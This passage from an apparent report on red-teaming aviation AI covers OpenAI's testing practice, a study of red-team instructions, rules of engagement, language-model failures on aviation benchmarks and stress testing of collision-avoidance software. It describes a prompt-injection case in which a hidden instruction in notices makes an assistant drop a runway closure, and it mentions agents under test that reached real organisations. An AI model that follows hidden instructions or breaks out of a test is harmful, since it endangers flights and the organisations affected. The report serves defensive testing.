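But a planning tool can make a controller's job harder. Suppose SMART suggested routes around a storm for 40 flights and sent them all through one sector. Each route could look sensible to the airline, while the sector's controller had too many aircraft to handle. Airlines can judge whether a route saves time or fuel, but a controller is more likely to notice the overload. The public evidence therefore gives more support to the demand for published tests, with controllers taking part, than to the demand for a pause.

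### Internal, external and automated teams

A developer can test with its own staff, bring in outsiders or have software generate the tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI combines the three. The table below applies the same comparison to aviation.

| Team | Independence | Access | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
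| Internal | Low, because its employer wants the product to succeed | Deep, including confidential designs and unfinished versions | Moderate | Good on known weaknesses, poor on assumptions that the whole company shares |
| External | Higher, but the developer often chooses and pays the team | Whatever the developer grants | High for each session | Good on unfamiliar failures, but only a small number of cases |
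| Automated | Depends on who sets it up | Needs a direct software connection | Low for each test once it is running | Thousands of variations, but poor at judging which ones matter |

OpenAI first chooses the areas to test and the people to test them. It then decides which version of the system the testers will use, gives them instructions and a way to record results, and turns their findings into repeatable tests. The choice of people depends on the product. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

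Testers who receive an early model without safeguards can see how the model itself behaves, but later changes may make their findings obsolete. Testing a released product shows how all the safeguards work together, but by then the public is already using it. For the readback checker, the team could start with the speech recogniser's raw transcripts and later test the complete system on a controller's display. The transcripts would show whether a missed warning came from a transcription error or from the comparison software.

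Outside testers can find things nobody planned to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for the problem. The company also had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from those written by human testers of DALL-E 3. Air traffic controllers could similarly record 20 wrong readbacks for a program to vary.

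The external testers in this arrangement are only partly independent. OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about priorities, although the outsiders can narrow or widen them. If the readback checker's developer never considered a failed audio feed, it might not give its outside team a way to simulate one. The account also comes from OpenAI and does not compare how many serious failures each kind of team found. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to afford this kind of testing at scale.

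### How instructions change the findings

The wording of a red team's instructions can affect its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, the expertise required and whether they defined harm.

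The researchers then ran an experiment in which an AI model played the red-teamer. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and used them against five models, including a copy of itself, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model scored the responses, and 20,812 were usable.

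| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The partial recovery for narrow descriptions came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell steadily as the description became narrower. The harm the instructions asked for mattered nearly as much as the model being attacked. Changing the harm shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model.

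The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about detail. The researchers deliberately varied the detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other features of those texts may explain part of the difference. More importantly, no people took part as red-teamers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make a model refuse to cooperate. Neither a controller reading out a wrong altitude nor a readback checker would refuse in that way.

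An aviation team should therefore focus on how instructions limit what an exercise can find, rather than copy a finding that short or long instructions work best. If the readback checker's developer asks testers to look only for wrong altitudes, the absence of missed headings from their report is not evidence that the checker catches wrong headings. The team can reduce this problem by giving some sessions a broad brief and others a specific hazard. It should also publish the instructions with the results, so that readers can see what nobody asked the testers to look for.

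### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written limits on a red team's work. The organisation that owns each piece of equipment has to approve the tests on it, so a developer cannot give permission for an airport or a radio network. The rules should also name who may approve a change of plan, because a tester who discovers an unexpected connection may be tempted to follow it.

Tests also have to stay away from live systems. The November shutdown shows how little it can take to disrupt air traffic, even without an attack. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that a contractor's technician in Arkansas forced through a second attempt to install a router after the first had failed. The network became unstable, and a flood of messages overloaded old copper lines.

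AI agents add another risk because they can take actions that no tester chose. Disclosures in 2026 revealed that agents under evaluation had reached real organisations through misconfigured tests. Even if a test environment is labelled "isolated", someone who did not build it should check that nothing inside it can reach outside systems, and repeat the check after every change. Testers of the readback checker should use recorded or simulated audio with no transmitter attached, and a copy of the controller's display that has no connection to the operational network.

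The rules also need conditions for stopping a session immediately, separate from the rule for deciding when the team has tested enough. A session should stop if there is any sign that test data has left the environment, or if a participant becomes distressed, as a controller might when re-enacting an accident that killed a colleague. After a stop, the team should find out what happened before it tries again. The technician in Arkansas might have avoided the shutdown if a second attempt had required someone else's approval after the first one failed.

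Finally, the rules cover how the team records and reports findings. OpenAI's testers usually record the input and output, the type of problem, its level of risk and why they chose that level. An aviation team should add the software version and the traffic situation so that engineers can reproduce the failure. The team should also restrict access to details that would help an attacker, but if the same weakness exists in equipment already in service, it has to tell the operator at once.

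### A team and charter for the readback checker

The red team for the invented readback checker could have nine core members. Two are controllers from different centres, one of them nominated by the controllers' union. Two are airline pilots, at least one of whom learned English as a second language. The others are an examiner, a safety engineer, a human-factors researcher, a tester of speech models and a security tester who knows aviation radio. A maintenance technician and a dispatcher each join for two sessions. The safety engineer leads the team and works for neither the developer nor the air traffic service.

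Their charter might read as follows. Its numbers are also invented.

1. **Authority.** The head of safety at the air traffic service approves the plan. The developer pays for the work but cannot remove a team member or a finding.
2. **Access.** The team receives the raw transcripts, the complete system and a record of every software change. The developer does not change the version under test during a session.
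3. **Instructions.** Four of the 12 sessions have a one-sentence brief: "Find ways in which this system could leave a pilot following the wrong instruction." The other eight each start from an item on the hazard list. Experts write their own cases before they see anyone else's examples.
4. **Isolation.** All audio is recorded or simulated. A network engineer from outside the project checks the test environment each morning, and no session starts without that engineer's signature.
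5. **Stopping.** Any member can stop a session without giving a reason. Only the team leader and the network engineer, acting together, can restart it.
6. **Urgent findings.** If a failure could affect equipment already in use, the team leader informs the air traffic service within an hour.
7. **Protection.** The report does not link findings to individual controllers or pilots, and their employers agree in writing not to punish them for what they report.
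8. **Publication.** The developer has ten working days to correct factual errors. The team then publishes its instructions, its findings without details useful to an attacker, any disagreements among its members and a list of the hazards it did not test.

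## Testing language models on aviation tasks

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. In the readback checker, such a model might compare a transcript of the pilot's words with the controller's instruction.

Language models tend to fail at aviation work in six ways, and a red team can plan sessions around each. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and experiments rather than red teams, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how well a current product will perform.

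### Right style, wrong decision

Air traffic controllers use short, standard phrases, which language models imitate well. A wrong instruction can therefore sound just like a right one.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The researchers gave each model the pilot's real radio calls one at a time and compared its replies with those of the real controllers. They ran the 36-exchange transcript 540 times, varying the model, its prompt (the starting instructions), whether it saw a transcript of another flight as an example, and whether the conversation history contained the model's own earlier replies or the real controllers'.

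Their main automatic measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. The best setup reached 0.31, though the measure is crude, so this may be less bad than it sounds. If the controller said "contact Hayward tower one two zero decimal two", the output "contact Oakland tower one one eight decimal three" would score 0.5, despite sending the pilot to the wrong tower. "Switch to Hayward on one twenty point two" would score only 0.375, although the tower and frequency are both correct.

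Ratings of the replies are more informative. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated 4,500 of them from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. The researchers had picked the replies that most resembled the real ones, so the full set was probably worse. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies also scored correctness lowest. The expert's average for correctness was 3.79, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5 for the same replies. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have made the two sets of ratings more alike.

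The models could not have avoided some of these errors. The real controllers warned the pilot about an Airbus taking off and a helicopter nearby, but the models were given only the conversation. The low rating for correctness therefore partly reflects missing information. Teams testing a real product should give it the data it will have in service.

Mistakes can also build on each other. When the models saw the example flight and their own earlier replies, the average score was 0.244 with the shortest prompt and 0.159 with the strictest. Under the strictest prompt, they repeatedly answered "Roger", even when they should have handed the pilot over to another tower. Replacing their earlier replies with the real controllers' raised that prompt's score to 0.224. This recovery was specific to the strictest prompt. Across all five prompts, using the real controllers' replies raised the score by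 only 0.010, which could easily be chance.

The strict prompt may have started the habit, because it tells the model to answer "Roger" to more than a dozen kinds of call. Ghazanfari and colleagues wrote rules based on mistakes that a pilot had found in earlier replies, then added more rules to test whether a prompt could be too specific. A red team's findings can similarly turn into a long list of prohibitions.

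Testers should look for this failure by running whole conversations instead of single questions. They can plant one wrong reply early on, see whether the model recovers, and then replay the conversation with the correct reply. If the model fails only after the planted mistake, it is building on the error. If it fails both times, it probably could not handle that exchange even without the mistake. The readback checker would face the same risk if it kept a record of each aircraft's assigned altitude, since one misheard number could make it compare several later readbacks with the wrong value.

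### Lost runways, conditions and limits

A model can recognise that an instruction is about taxiing and still miss where the aircraft has to stop. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 transmissions between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport. Each model read a transcript and had to identify the type of action and details such as the callsign, taxiway, runway and any condition.

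The researchers gave each model a risk score that weights errors by the harm they could cause, with 1 being perfect. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.69. The researchers also used a stricter score that gives no credit for a transmission unless the model gets the action and all its critical details right. GPT-5.1 scored highest on that measure, at 0.42, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.25.

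The leading models often identified callsigns with more than 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for runways, falling below 20 percent for some models, and several models also had difficulty with conditions. The runway results are based on only 68 of the nearly 4,800 labelled items. Runway errors are still serious, because a taxi instruction without its runway limit can put an aircraft in front of another that is landing.

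Speech recognition made the results far worse. Chang and colleagues passed the original audio through five speech recognisers and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Its risk score fell from 0.45 on clean text to at most 0.07 on these transcripts, and no transmission came out completely right. With one of the recognisers, the model still identified the type of action as well as it had on clean text. It could often tell that somebody was receiving a taxi instruction, but it lost details such as which aircraft was meant and where that aircraft had to stop.

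This result may not hold for a purpose-built product, because the recognisers were general-purpose and the researchers tried only one language model with them. Spelling may also account for part of the fall, because a detail counts as correct only if its words almost completely match the reference. For example, "20L" could count as an error for "two zero left" unless software first converts both to the same form. Even so, a team that tested only typed transcripts would have missed most of the problem.

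For the readback checker, controllers could write pairs of instructions that differ by a word or two but mean very different things, such as "hold short of runway two zero left" and "cross runway two zero left", or "after passing RIVER" and "before passing RIVER". The team would then test the checker on each pair as typed text, a clean recording and noisy radio audio. If the checker can distinguish the two instructions in text but not over the radio, the speech recogniser is the likely cause. If it also fails on text, better audio will not fix the problem. The section on scoring covers a benchmark, published in August 2026, that tests models on readbacks directly.

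### Gaps in rules and operational knowledge

Language models are trained on a lot of text about aviation, but the rule that matters may be in one airport's manual. For *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) worked with other aviation practitioners to write and review 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, international and US rules, and some general knowledge. As of 29 June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the 44 models tested, at 82.7 percent, compared with about 75 percent for the leading models in early 2025.

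Aviation professionals scored about 95 percent on some of the questions, but they were a small group of volunteers taking an informal quiz at a conference. Small differences between models are also weak evidence. With 300 questions, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so its 2.4-point lead over GPT-5 may be luck.

The models did worst on US regulations, where they got 53 percent of the answers wrong on average, compared with about 23 percent for both ground operations and international rules. Some of the answers counted as wrong were right, because the answer key had errors. Brooker and Hughes noticed that nearly all the models gave the same "wrong" answer to certain questions, so they checked the regulations and corrected two errors in the key. They suspect there are a few more. A red team can check its own test cases the same way before blaming the product.

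One real failure concerned safety cones. The manual behind the question requires a cone under the tail when an aircraft arrives and leaves the other positions to industry guidance or the airline. Almost every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice but not required by this manual. This error is easy to overlook because the answer is fine at most airports and so won't surprise a reader.

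Testers should therefore look for places where a local rule differs from common practice or has recently changed. A maintenance technician could give the model the old and new versions of a page and ask which torque setting applies today. The team might test the readback checker on phraseology from different countries. US controllers say "point" in a radio frequency, while the international standard is "decimal", and a checker that treated these as different values would produce false warnings.

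A high score on Pre-Flight would not show that a model is fit for safety work, and its developers restrict the benchmark to business operations that are not safety-critical. The questions are multiple-choice, and recognising the right answer among four or five options is easier than producing it without them. The questions also come from public documents, so the models may have seen the material in training. Brooker and Hughes are preparing a harder set that they will keep private, and a red team should also keep its best questions unpublished.

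### Predictions that break physical or safety limits

A language model asked where an aircraft will be in a second or two can produce numbers that look reasonable individually but cannot all be true. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on predicting an aircraft's next state, including speed, altitude and bank angle, using data from 708 segments of real flights in two types of light aircraft.

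In a closer comparison of several setups, the language models were fairly accurate in cruise and descent, but their average error rose above 13 in climb and approach. The error of FlightPatchNet, a specialised forecasting program, stayed below 8. These averages combine quantities in different units, so they are useful only for comparing models. PilotBench also gives a combined score and describes 40 percent of it as instruction-following and safety. That part measures whether the model filled in all the fields with valid values in the right format, so a prediction of a crash could get full marks for it.

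*FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed test built on the same data. The researchers screened 66 models and fully scored 21, excluding many of the others because their output was not reliably complete and readable. In one failure, a model had an aircraft change heading by 180 degrees in one second. In another, a model had an aircraft jump from 2,156 feet to 15,847 feet while descending slightly.

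A third model's mistake takes more knowledge to spot. It predicted a bank of 28.7 degrees, a ground speed of 250 knots and a turn rate of 0.8 degrees per second. In a steady, coordinated turn, the turn rate depends on the other two values:

turn rate (in radians per second) = *g* × tan(bank angle) ÷ speed

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and 250 knots is about 129 metres per second. The answer is about 0.042 radians (2.4 degrees) per second, three times the model's figure. A pilot would probably object to the speed first, because the fastest ground speed in the PilotBench data is 106 knots. But the basic range check in FLY-EVAL++ accepts airspeeds of up to 500 knots, so a light aircraft at 400 knots would pass.

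The paper's main finding is that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in safety. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-3-Pro, for example, score 91.8 and 92.6 for accuracy but 64.5 and 92.7 for safety. However, the safety score measures the size of errors in airspeed, altitude and vertical speed rather than counting broken limits, and an altitude error of only 10 feet earns zero. The accuracy score divides each error by the full range of possible values. If the range for altitude is the 61,000 feet in the paper's table of limits, 10 feet is less than 0.02 percent of it. A model's two scores can therefore differ just because the safety score is much more sensitive to small errors.

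FLY-EVAL++ also tested a version of the safety score that checked whether predictions stayed within broad limits. The models' scores on this version barely differed when they predicted one step from the current state, and were identical when they predicted three steps. The paper therefore provides good evidence that some models make larger errors in important values, but little evidence that those models break safety limits more often.

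When the models had a short history and predicted one second ahead, their average safety score was 97.1, but it fell to 71.2 when they predicted three steps. This suggests that a red team can provoke failures by asking for longer predictions and concentrating on moments when several things change at once, such as levelling off or turning towards the runway. Engineers can then check each prediction against the specific aircraft's flight manual and equations like the one above.

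### Pressure, missing facts and hidden instructions

A language model may give the right answer and then abandon it when the user objects. For example, a captain who wants to leave on time might ask an assistant whether the aircraft can take off with ice on the wings. The assistant says no. The captain replies that it's only a thin layer, that three other aircraft have just left and that he has been flying for 30 years.

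Testers can add objections that give the model no good reason to change its answer, one at a time, to find out which ones change it anyway. They should also include a good reason, such as a report that the ground crew has removed the ice, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would pass. Experienced pilots and dispatchers are especially useful for this work because they know which arguments people use. The main aviation tests don't check whether a model gives in to bad objections. In the Ghazanfari and colleagues experiment, the pilot's words come from a fixed transcript, so the pilot can't dispute the model's answer, and Brooker and Hughes ask each question only once.

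To test how a model handles missing information, the team takes a question that the model answers correctly, removes one necessary fact and asks again. For example, a dispatcher might ask whether an aircraft can use a short runway but leave out its weight. The model should ask for the weight, and it fails if it assumes one and answers confidently.

In the San Francisco experiment, the models began to invent wind and altimeter settings when the history contained the real controllers' replies, which included such values. The models' average rating for avoiding invented information fell from 2.9 to 2.4. An altimeter setting is the pressure value that makes an altimeter read correctly, and an error of 0.1 inches of mercury puts the indicated altitude off by about 100 feet.

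A benchmark can even reward guessing. Four of the Pre-Flight questions depend on a figure that the models never receive. Brooker and Hughes keep them as extremely hard items, arguing that a model might work out what the figure shows. For safety work, it would be better to give credit for saying that the figure is missing. Similarly, when a transmission is partly blocked, the readback checker should show the controller that it could not check the readback.

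The last problem in this group is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model is supposed to read. The model receives both its own instructions and the material as text, and it may not distinguish between them. Aviation produces plenty of such material, including NOTAMs, which are notices about closed runways, broken lights and other temporary changes. Pilots and dispatchers have to read long lists of them, and *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) and *Knots* (2025) use language models to interpret them.

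Suppose an assistant summarises 60 notices for a flight, and a hidden instruction makes it leave out a runway closure. The summary would look normal, and the dispatcher would have little reason to check the original list. Only certain offices can issue official notices, so an attacker would need to compromise one or alter a notice in transit. Emails, passenger messages and scanned maintenance records are easier to reach, and an assistant may read them alongside the notices.

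A red team can safely test whether a model follows instructions hidden in a document by using invented documents in an isolated copy of the system. The team plants a harmless instruction, such as one to add a particular word to the summary, and checks whether the word appears only when the instruction is present. It should then repeat the test in other fields and file types, because a filter may cover only some of them. It should also check whether the assistant can do more than write summaries, because an attacker could do much more with one that can file a flight plan or send a message.

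If the readback checker uses a language model to compare transcripts, anything said on the frequency reaches that model as text. The security tester should find out whether speech addressed to the software can change its result.

### Risk judgement

A language model may have all the facts and still accept a risk that no pilot would. *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (De Morais, Giollo and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem and proposed domain-specific red-teaming as one remedy. The researchers gave six scenarios to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and Phi-3-Mini-Instruct, a small language model they had trained further on Wikipedia, aviation texts and US accident reports.

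Each scenario offers a safe and a risky option. Slides from De Morais and colleagues give the full wording. In the radar scenario, a crew member suggests switching off the weather radar to reduce workload and perhaps reset a faulty sensor, despite bad weather ahead. In another, a warning suggests that a critical system may fail and that continuing could cause the loss of an engine in a remote area. In the third operational scenario, the choice is between a longer route and one through a severe storm that could damage the aircraft.

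| Scenario | Risky option | Pilots who chose it | Lay people who chose it | Did the model choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather radar | Switch it off and try a reset | 0% | 22% | Yes |
| Possible system failure | Continue as planned | 0% | 31% | Yes |
| Severe storm | Fly through it | 0% | 47% | Yes |
| Rescue | Go back for more people | 0% | 18% | Yes |
| 600 passengers, described as deaths | Gamble | 100% | 65% | Yes |
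| 600 passengers, described as lives saved | Gamble | 43% | 47% | No |

The last two scenarios present the same choice in different words. Either 200 of the 600 passengers survive for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that everyone survives and a two-in-three chance that nobody does. The expected number of survivors is 200 with either option. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk, predicts that people will gamble more readily when the outcomes are described as losses, and the pilots' choices matched that prediction.

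De Morais and colleagues conclude that the model copies human biases in abstract puzzles but lacks the pilots' safety culture. They argue that pilots recognise a dangerous situation and treat certain actions as forbidden, without weighing the odds. They describe the model's reasoning as utilitarian, meaning it aims for the best total outcome.

The rescue scenario supports that description best. A pilot has 20 rescued people aboard, and another 30 are waiting in worsening conditions. Going back for them gives a 50 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 50 percent chance of losing everyone, so the expected number of survivors is 25, compared with 20 for leaving at once. Going back saves more people on average whenever the chance of success is above 40 percent.

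The gamble raises the expected number of survivors among the 30 people waiting from zero to 15, but lowers it among the 20 already aboard from 20 to 10. All the pilots refused to put those 20 at risk. The researchers attribute this to a duty of care to the people already aboard, which a calculation based only on total survivors leaves out.

The utilitarian explanation works less well for other answers. Flying through a severe storm saves time but puts everybody in danger, so someone trying to save the most lives would take the longer route. The order of the options could also explain most of the model's answers, and more simply. The slides always list the risky option second, and the model chose the second option five times out of six. Some language models favour an answer because of its position. If the model saw the options in that order, the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for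 risk from a tendency to pick the second option.

The statistics are a bigger problem. The researchers report that the pilots and the model differed significantly in the three operational scenarios, with *p* below 0.005 on Fisher's exact test. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. In each of these scenarios, 36 pilots chose the safe option and one model chose the risky one. If all 37 were equally likely to have made the risky choice, the chance that the model made it would be 1 in 37, or about 0.027, which is the smallest *p*-value the test can produce from these numbers. The researchers also say they corrected for testing six scenarios, which would raise the *p*-value to about 0.16. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they do not use inferential statistics on the model.

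Some of the percentages also don't fit a group of 36 people. Six people are 17 percent and seven are 19 percent, so 18 percent is impossible, as are 43 and 65. A few missing answers could explain this, but the paper does not mention any. The model received an account of an aviation incident with its questions, and the researchers don't say whether the people read it too.

The evidence for a difference between pilots and lay people is much stronger. In the storm scenario, none of the pilots chose the risky option, compared with about 17 of the 36 lay people, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But these were answers to a questionnaire, and pilots might behave differently when tired and short of fuel.

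A sound repeat would need several current models and dozens of scenarios, each in several wordings and with the options in both orders. Running one model 36 times would not be equivalent to testing 36 pilots, because the runs share the same training and would tend to repeat the same mistakes. In some scenarios, the cautious-looking choice should be dangerous, such as turning back over mountains with little fuel. Otherwise a model could pass by always choosing the option that sounds safer. People and models should receive the same information and be able to ask for more.

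Test scenarios need careful wording. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), a study of how models choose between gambles, finds that the way a scenario is described influences their answers more than whether they attempt a calculation. When the study presents the choices in purely mathematical form, the pattern that prospect theory predicts disappears. The effect is also stronger in military and sporting scenarios than in civilian ones, so results from one kind of scenario may not carry over to a cockpit.

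*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with people who had answered a survey and found both models more cautious than the people, so a taste for risk is not common to all language models. The models predicted the answers from Nanjing and Hong Kong less accurately in Chinese than in English, so an international airline would need to test in every language its crews use. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the De Morais and colleagues study with pilots and current models.

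De Morais and colleagues propose continuous testing by aviation experts, and not only AI researchers, to find failures that the training data did not cover. The developers would fix what the experts find, and the experts would then test again. They also recommend training on expert feedback, explicit duty rules and hard limits on what the model may do. De Morais and colleagues did not try out any of these proposals, and their own experiment was a fixed questionnaire rather than a search for failures.

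The pilots' answers are the best support for the proposal. All 36 agreed on the three operational scenarios and the rescue, which gives a red team a clear standard for judging a model. In the version of the passenger dilemma that describes lives saved, 43 percent gambled, so testers would have no professional basis for calling either answer wrong. A team could start with the storm scenario, where pilots agree, and make the safe choice steadily harder by reducing the fuel, adding a sick passenger or closing the alternate airport, until pilots begin to disagree. A model that chose the storm well before that point would be taking risks that the profession rejects.

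## Searching simulated flight for failures

A collision avoidance or automatic landing system reacts to its surroundings many times during a flight, and it may fail only after a particular series of gusts, sensor errors and pilot actions. Testing every such series in real flight would be slow and dangerous, so engineers simulate them, but the few that cause a failure are hard to find.

### Why random simulation finds so few failures

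In Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw each flight at random from a statistical model of the real world and count the failures. For collision avoidance they use an encounter model, which describes how aircraft behave when they are close together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes US models based on nine months of radar tracks. One part of such a model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates their changes from moment to moment.

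The failure engineers usually count is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If one encounter in a billion ends this way, ten billion random encounters would produce about ten near mid-air collisions, though chance could easily make it seven or thirteen.

Slow simulators make that many runs impractical. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 random runs of a commercial self-driving truck's software, and none ended in a collision. At that speed, a billion runs would take about 1,500 years.

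### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method with five parts:

1. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment, such as other aircraft, pilots and weather.
2. The disturbances are whatever the search may change, such as a gust or a pilot's turn. A probability model gives the likelihood of each.
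3. The failure event is an exact condition, such as a near mid-air collision.
4. The reward is a score that favours flights ending in failure and, among those, the most probable.
5. The search tries many sequences and uses their rewards to choose what to try next.

The objective is to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), on condition that *s*ₙ is a failure.

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the disturbance at that step, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the likelihood of that disturbance in that state.

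Suppose an aircraft on approach can meet a gust in each of four seconds, and the gusts are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Relative to calm air, a gust of *x* standard deviations has a log-likelihood of −*x*²/2. One gust of 4 standard deviations and three calm seconds add up to −8, while four gusts of 1.5 add up to 4 × (−1.125), or −4.5. The difference is 3.5, so the sequence of four moderate gusts is *e*³·⁵, or about 33, times likelier. If both sequences end in failure, the team should report that one first.

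These likelihoods rank failures, but they don't give the probability that a failure will happen. Comparing sequences of different lengths takes care, because each extra step multiplies the likelihood by another factor.

The reward turns this objective into a score. Each step adds the logarithm of its disturbance's likelihood, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. A flight that ends in failure also earns a fixed bonus. A flight that ends safely loses more points the further it was from failing. This penalty guides the search toward failures by penalizing a miss of 600 feet less than a miss of 6,000.

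The penalty has to be large enough that a harmless flight scores worse than a failure. If the bonus is zero and a calm flight loses only 3 points for missing, its score of −3 beats the −4.5 of the four gusts, and the search returns the calm flight. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids this in its collision avoidance example by making the penalty infinite. When Warner and colleagues raised the fixed part of the penalty from 500 to 10,000, the share of training runs that ended in a collision rose from 45 to 96 percent, but the disturbances became much less probable.

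Lee and colleagues tested collision avoidance software that came as a compiled program, so they could not read or set its internal state. They searched over seeds instead, which are the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so a saved list of seeds can be used to replay a failure.

They organised the seeds as a tree, with each branch a possible next step. At each point, the search either adds a new seed or follows the branch with the highest value of

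*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *Q* is the average reward found along that branch so far, *N* is the number of visits to that point, *n* is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the flight with random seeds and updates the averages behind it.

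Warner and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbance to choose in each situation. The program can apply what it learns to similar situations. When they moved the point where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck by 5 metres in either direction, all 100 runs of each new version ended in a collision.

### The search of ACAS X

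The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as part of the validation team, so their results don't describe the finished product. They started two-aircraft encounters from situations likely to lead to a near-collision. In three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft converged on a point from equal angles. The simulated sensors had no errors, and the pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The search controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time.

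| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 18 situations |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS succeeds | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X succeeds | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 situations. Because it steered every flight towards a near-collision, the 18 percent does not estimate how often they would happen in ordinary flight. In the other 82 situations, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

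In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so one began its climb from below the other. Other failures occurred only when a pilot dived at the last moment or manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it. Lee and colleagues judged these extremely unlikely in practice.

The most useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinated them in pairs, so an aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others go around it. In these flights, all three received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw, so the result is good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

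For the comparisons with TCAS, the search ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded failure in only one. Comparing the number of starting situations (10 against 22) is better than comparing the number of failures (28 against 39), because several failures from one start may be nearly identical. The search also exposed a trade-off in ACAS X, which warns later than TCAS to reduce unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

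The findings contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, a US standards body, accepted in September 2018. Katz and colleagues list later applications to flight management systems and language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

### Finding different failures

A search for the single most likely failure tends to find similar failures repeatedly. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a generative model to produce many different failures. Warner and colleagues compared this method with adaptive stress testing on the commercial truck software. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, without changing the driving software.

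The generative model started from 500 random sequences of errors. In each round, the researchers kept the 30 percent that brought the vehicles closest together, trained the model on them and used it to generate more. Both searches then had 300 evaluation runs.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-likelihood of the failures | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
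| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Generative sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions with far less computation, but most followed one pattern. They were also less likely than those from the generative model, even though the method is meant to find the most likely failure. Training time was limited and differences in run length affect the totals, so the result doesn't prove that the method must do worse. Still, a team should not assume that the first failure a search returns is the most likely one.

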